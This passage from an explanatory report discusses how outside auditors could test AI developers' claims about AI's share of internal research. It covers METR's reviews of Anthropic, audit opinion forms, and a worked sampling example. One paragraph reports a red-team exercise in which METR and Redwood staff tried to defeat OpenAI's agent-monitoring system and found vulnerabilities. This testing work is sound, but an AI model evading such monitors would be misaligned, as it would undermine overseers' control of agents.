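Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when it needs stronger safeguards. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading METR's autumn findings, Cotra went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy (quoted by Mowshowitz).

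METR examined another part of the August report with far less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. Two METR reviews of the same document can therefore deserve different levels of confidence. Each opinion should state what evidence the reviewer tested, so that readers don't mistake a reading of the company's argument for a check of its records.

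### Whether METR tested the 26%

METR's main conclusions do not mention the claim that Claude led 26% of the work, and neither does the summary of its data that Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of what it shared, so METR may have seen the index data, but the 26% figure is best treated as untested.

The acceleration estimate cannot replace the missing evidence about Claude's share, because METR would have measured 1.9 whether a better rater put that share at 26% or 15%.

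Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Todd wrote that this matched the results of other methods. That agreement does not verify the index, because any errors in the index's ratings carry over to a forecast based on it.

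### Responses and work at other developers

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, he also said that METR reached its conclusions with complete independence. Anthropic's promised report is to cover the speed of the company's progress and its position under its own safety policy. If the report includes the intermediate measures behind METR's estimate, other researchers could begin to check the result.

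On 23 November 2026, METR's list of updates included no similar study of acceleration at another developer. In METR's most recent work at OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Those vulnerabilities matter to an auditor who plans to rely on the monitoring records, but the exercise did not measure how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI.

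METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four companies, but it examined the risks from AI agents used inside them. METR acknowledged that this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants regular outside assessments of developers' internal AI use to become normal throughout the industry.

### Four forms of opinion

Financial auditors have standard forms of opinion that make it harder to obscure a serious problem. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets rules for these opinions. Its *ISA 705 (Revised)* covers problems in financial statements, while its *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* covers assurance on other kinds of information, which could include an AI-use figure.

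If the auditor finds no important problem, they give an unmodified opinion, also called an unqualified or clean opinion. Otherwise, the form of the opinion depends on the type of problem and how much of the claim it affects. A problem is "material" if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the claim, and "pervasive" if it affects too much of the claim for the auditor to simply make an exception for one part.

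| Problem | Material, but limited to one part | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has found an error | Qualified: the claim is right except for that part | Adverse: the claim is wrong |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified: the claim is right except for the part the auditor could not check | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

An adverse opinion and a disclaimer are easy to confuse. An auditor who traces 900 tasks and finds that the company overstated AI's share gives an adverse opinion. If the company never lets the auditor open the tasks, the auditor gives a disclaimer, even if they suspect that the figure is too high.

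An auditor giving reasonable assurance states that the claim is right in all material respects, while one giving limited assurance states only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that it is wrong. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), a set of model reports for company claims about matters such as emissions, includes one that combines the two. An auditor could similarly use one report to give reasonable assurance on the number of agent runs and limited assurance on who directed them.

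Covering too many subjects in one report can confuse readers. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests separate reports when subjects have different users or need different criteria and evidence. For example, investors may want an opinion on the share of code that AI wrote, while a safety regulator may care more about whether people reviewed that code.

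METR words its findings differently, but these categories help explain its spring review, which judged two claims. METR accepted the claim that the risk was low, a verdict that resembled an unmodified opinion. It rejected the claim that Anthropic's report contained enough evidence to show this, which was closer to an adverse opinion. Saying only that METR "agreed with the conclusion" leaves out the second verdict.

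### A claim of 40% and a tolerance of 4 points

Suppose a laboratory claims that AI led 40% of its 20,000 research tasks in one quarter. Before testing begins, the laboratory and the auditor agree to treat an error of more than 4 percentage points in either direction as material.

The tolerance should reflect how people will use the figure. If a regulator requires stronger safeguards once AI leads 35% of the work, a tolerance of 4 points makes sense. A company that passed the audit with a claim of 40% would have a true share of at least 36%, still above the regulator's threshold. With a tolerance of 10 points, the true share could be above or below the threshold.

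The auditor draws a random sample of 232 tasks, and human reviewers find that AI led 74 of them, or 32%. The 95% margin of error is 6 points, so the true share is probably between 26% and 38%, which is 2 to 14 points below the claimed 40%. The auditor can't yet reach an opinion, because a 2-point error would be immaterial but a 14-point error would be material.

If the access agreement ended at this point, the auditor would have to give a disclaimer. The best estimate of the error is 8 points, twice the tolerance, but the evidence is too weak to support either an adverse or a clean opinion.

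The auditor instead adds 696 randomly chosen tasks, for a total of 928. Having four times as many tasks halves the margin of error. AI led 297 of the 928, which is again 32%, but the range is now 29% to 35%. The laboratory has therefore overstated AI's share by 5 to 11 points. That whole range is above the tolerance, so the error is material.

The same samples would lead to other decisions if the auditor had chosen another tolerance.

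| Tolerance | After 232 tasks (error of 2 to 14 points) | After 928 tasks (error of 5 to 11 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Material | Material |
| 4 points | Undecided | Material |
| 8 points | Undecided | Undecided |
| 12 points | Undecided | Immaterial |

The two sides should write the tolerance into the access agreement, because an auditor who set it after seeing the results could choose the verdict. The agreement should also include the rule for enlarging the sample, or the auditor could keep adding tasks and stop when the result happened to suit one side. Testing twice also raises the risk of a misleading result, and the auditor can allow for this by using a slightly wider margin each time.

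At an hour per task, one person would need about six weeks to check the first 232 tasks and about 25 weeks to check all 928. Confirming a correct figure would take even longer than exposing this wrong one. If the true share were exactly 40%, a sample of 928 would place the whole range within 4 points of the claim only about 40% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, the auditor would need about 1,950 tasks, or a year of one person's work. The auditor would need even more if tasks in the same project were similar.

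Given these calculations, a laboratory that is confident in its figure has a good reason to pay for a large sample, because with a small one the auditor would probably disclaim an opinion even if the figure were right.

### Writing the opinion

The type of opinion depends on what the laboratory published. If it published only the 40%, the error affects the whole claim, and the auditor gives an adverse opinion. If the 40% was one of ten figures in a longer report and the other nine were right, the auditor could give a qualified opinion that excludes it. A laboratory might prefer to publish the figure in a longer report, since a qualified opinion sounds much milder. The auditor should therefore give a separate opinion on any headline figure.

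The adverse opinion could read:

"In our opinion, the statement that AI led 40% of the laboratory's research tasks is materially wrong. We tested 928 of the 20,000 tasks and estimate that AI led 32% of all the tasks, with a 95% range of 29% to 35%. The agreed tolerance was 4 percentage points."

The auditor then explains the basis for the opinion, such as a rater that often placed AL3 work at AL4. A modified conclusion must come with this explanation, according to *Modifying a Conclusion*, aCOWtancy's study notes for accountancy students.

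The laboratory could correct its claim to 32% before publication. The auditor could then give an unmodified opinion, because the range of 29% to 35% is within 3 points of the new figure. The report should still give the original 40% alongside the correction.

### When other records disagree

Even a precise sample can lead to the wrong opinion if its records are incomplete or false, so the auditor compares the result with the code, agent and compute records before signing.

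Suppose the laboratory has corrected its claim to 32%, and version control records then show that in 65 of the 297 tasks reviewers had placed at AL4, the engineer discarded the agent's solution and wrote another by hand. The reviewers had missed this because they worked from messages and agent traces. They move the 65 tasks to lower levels and find no tasks that were rated too low. AI's share falls to 25%, with a range of about 22% to 28%. The 32% claim is now too high by between 4.2 and 9.8 points, so a clean opinion is no longer possible. The laboratory can lower its figure again or receive an adverse opinion.

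Agent records could instead support the laboratory's original claim of 40%. Suppose the agent platform contains 3,000 completed tasks that are missing from the laboratory's list. The auditor samples 300 of them and finds that AI led 90%. Adding all 3,000 to the list raises AI's estimated share from 32% to 39.6% (9,100 of 23,000 tasks), with a range of about 37% to 42%. The original claim is then within the tolerance.

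It would be right by luck, however, because the rater's overstatement and the gap in the list offset each other. If the laboratory had also stated that its task list was complete, the auditor would give a qualified opinion that accepts the percentage but rejects that statement.

If the laboratory refused to let anyone open the 3,000 missing tasks, the auditor would have to allow for AI having led all of them or none. With sampling error included, AI's share could be anywhere from about 25% to 43%. The reported 40% could be nearly 15 points too high or more than 3 points too low, so the auditor would have to give a disclaimer. An adverse opinion based on the listed tasks alone would have been a mistake.

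Compute records usually affect the opinion by showing whether the auditor can trust the other evidence. Suppose the agent traces imply 900,000 accelerator-hours of work, but the scheduler records and cloud invoices account for only 300,000 hours of internal inference. The laboratory may have rented chips through another supplier or counted cached text as newly processed. If it can document such an explanation, the opinion stays the same.

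If it cannot, some of the traces may be false, and the auditor cannot tell which. Every task that reviewers rated from those traces is then in doubt, so the auditor should disclaim an opinion, however narrow the margin of error. Proof that the laboratory had fabricated traces would be more serious. The auditor would then have to consider whether any of the laboratory's other records were reliable, and whether to resign. By contrast, a 2% gap between the traces and the compute records would not cast doubt on the traces as a whole, and the auditor could describe it in the report without changing the opinion.
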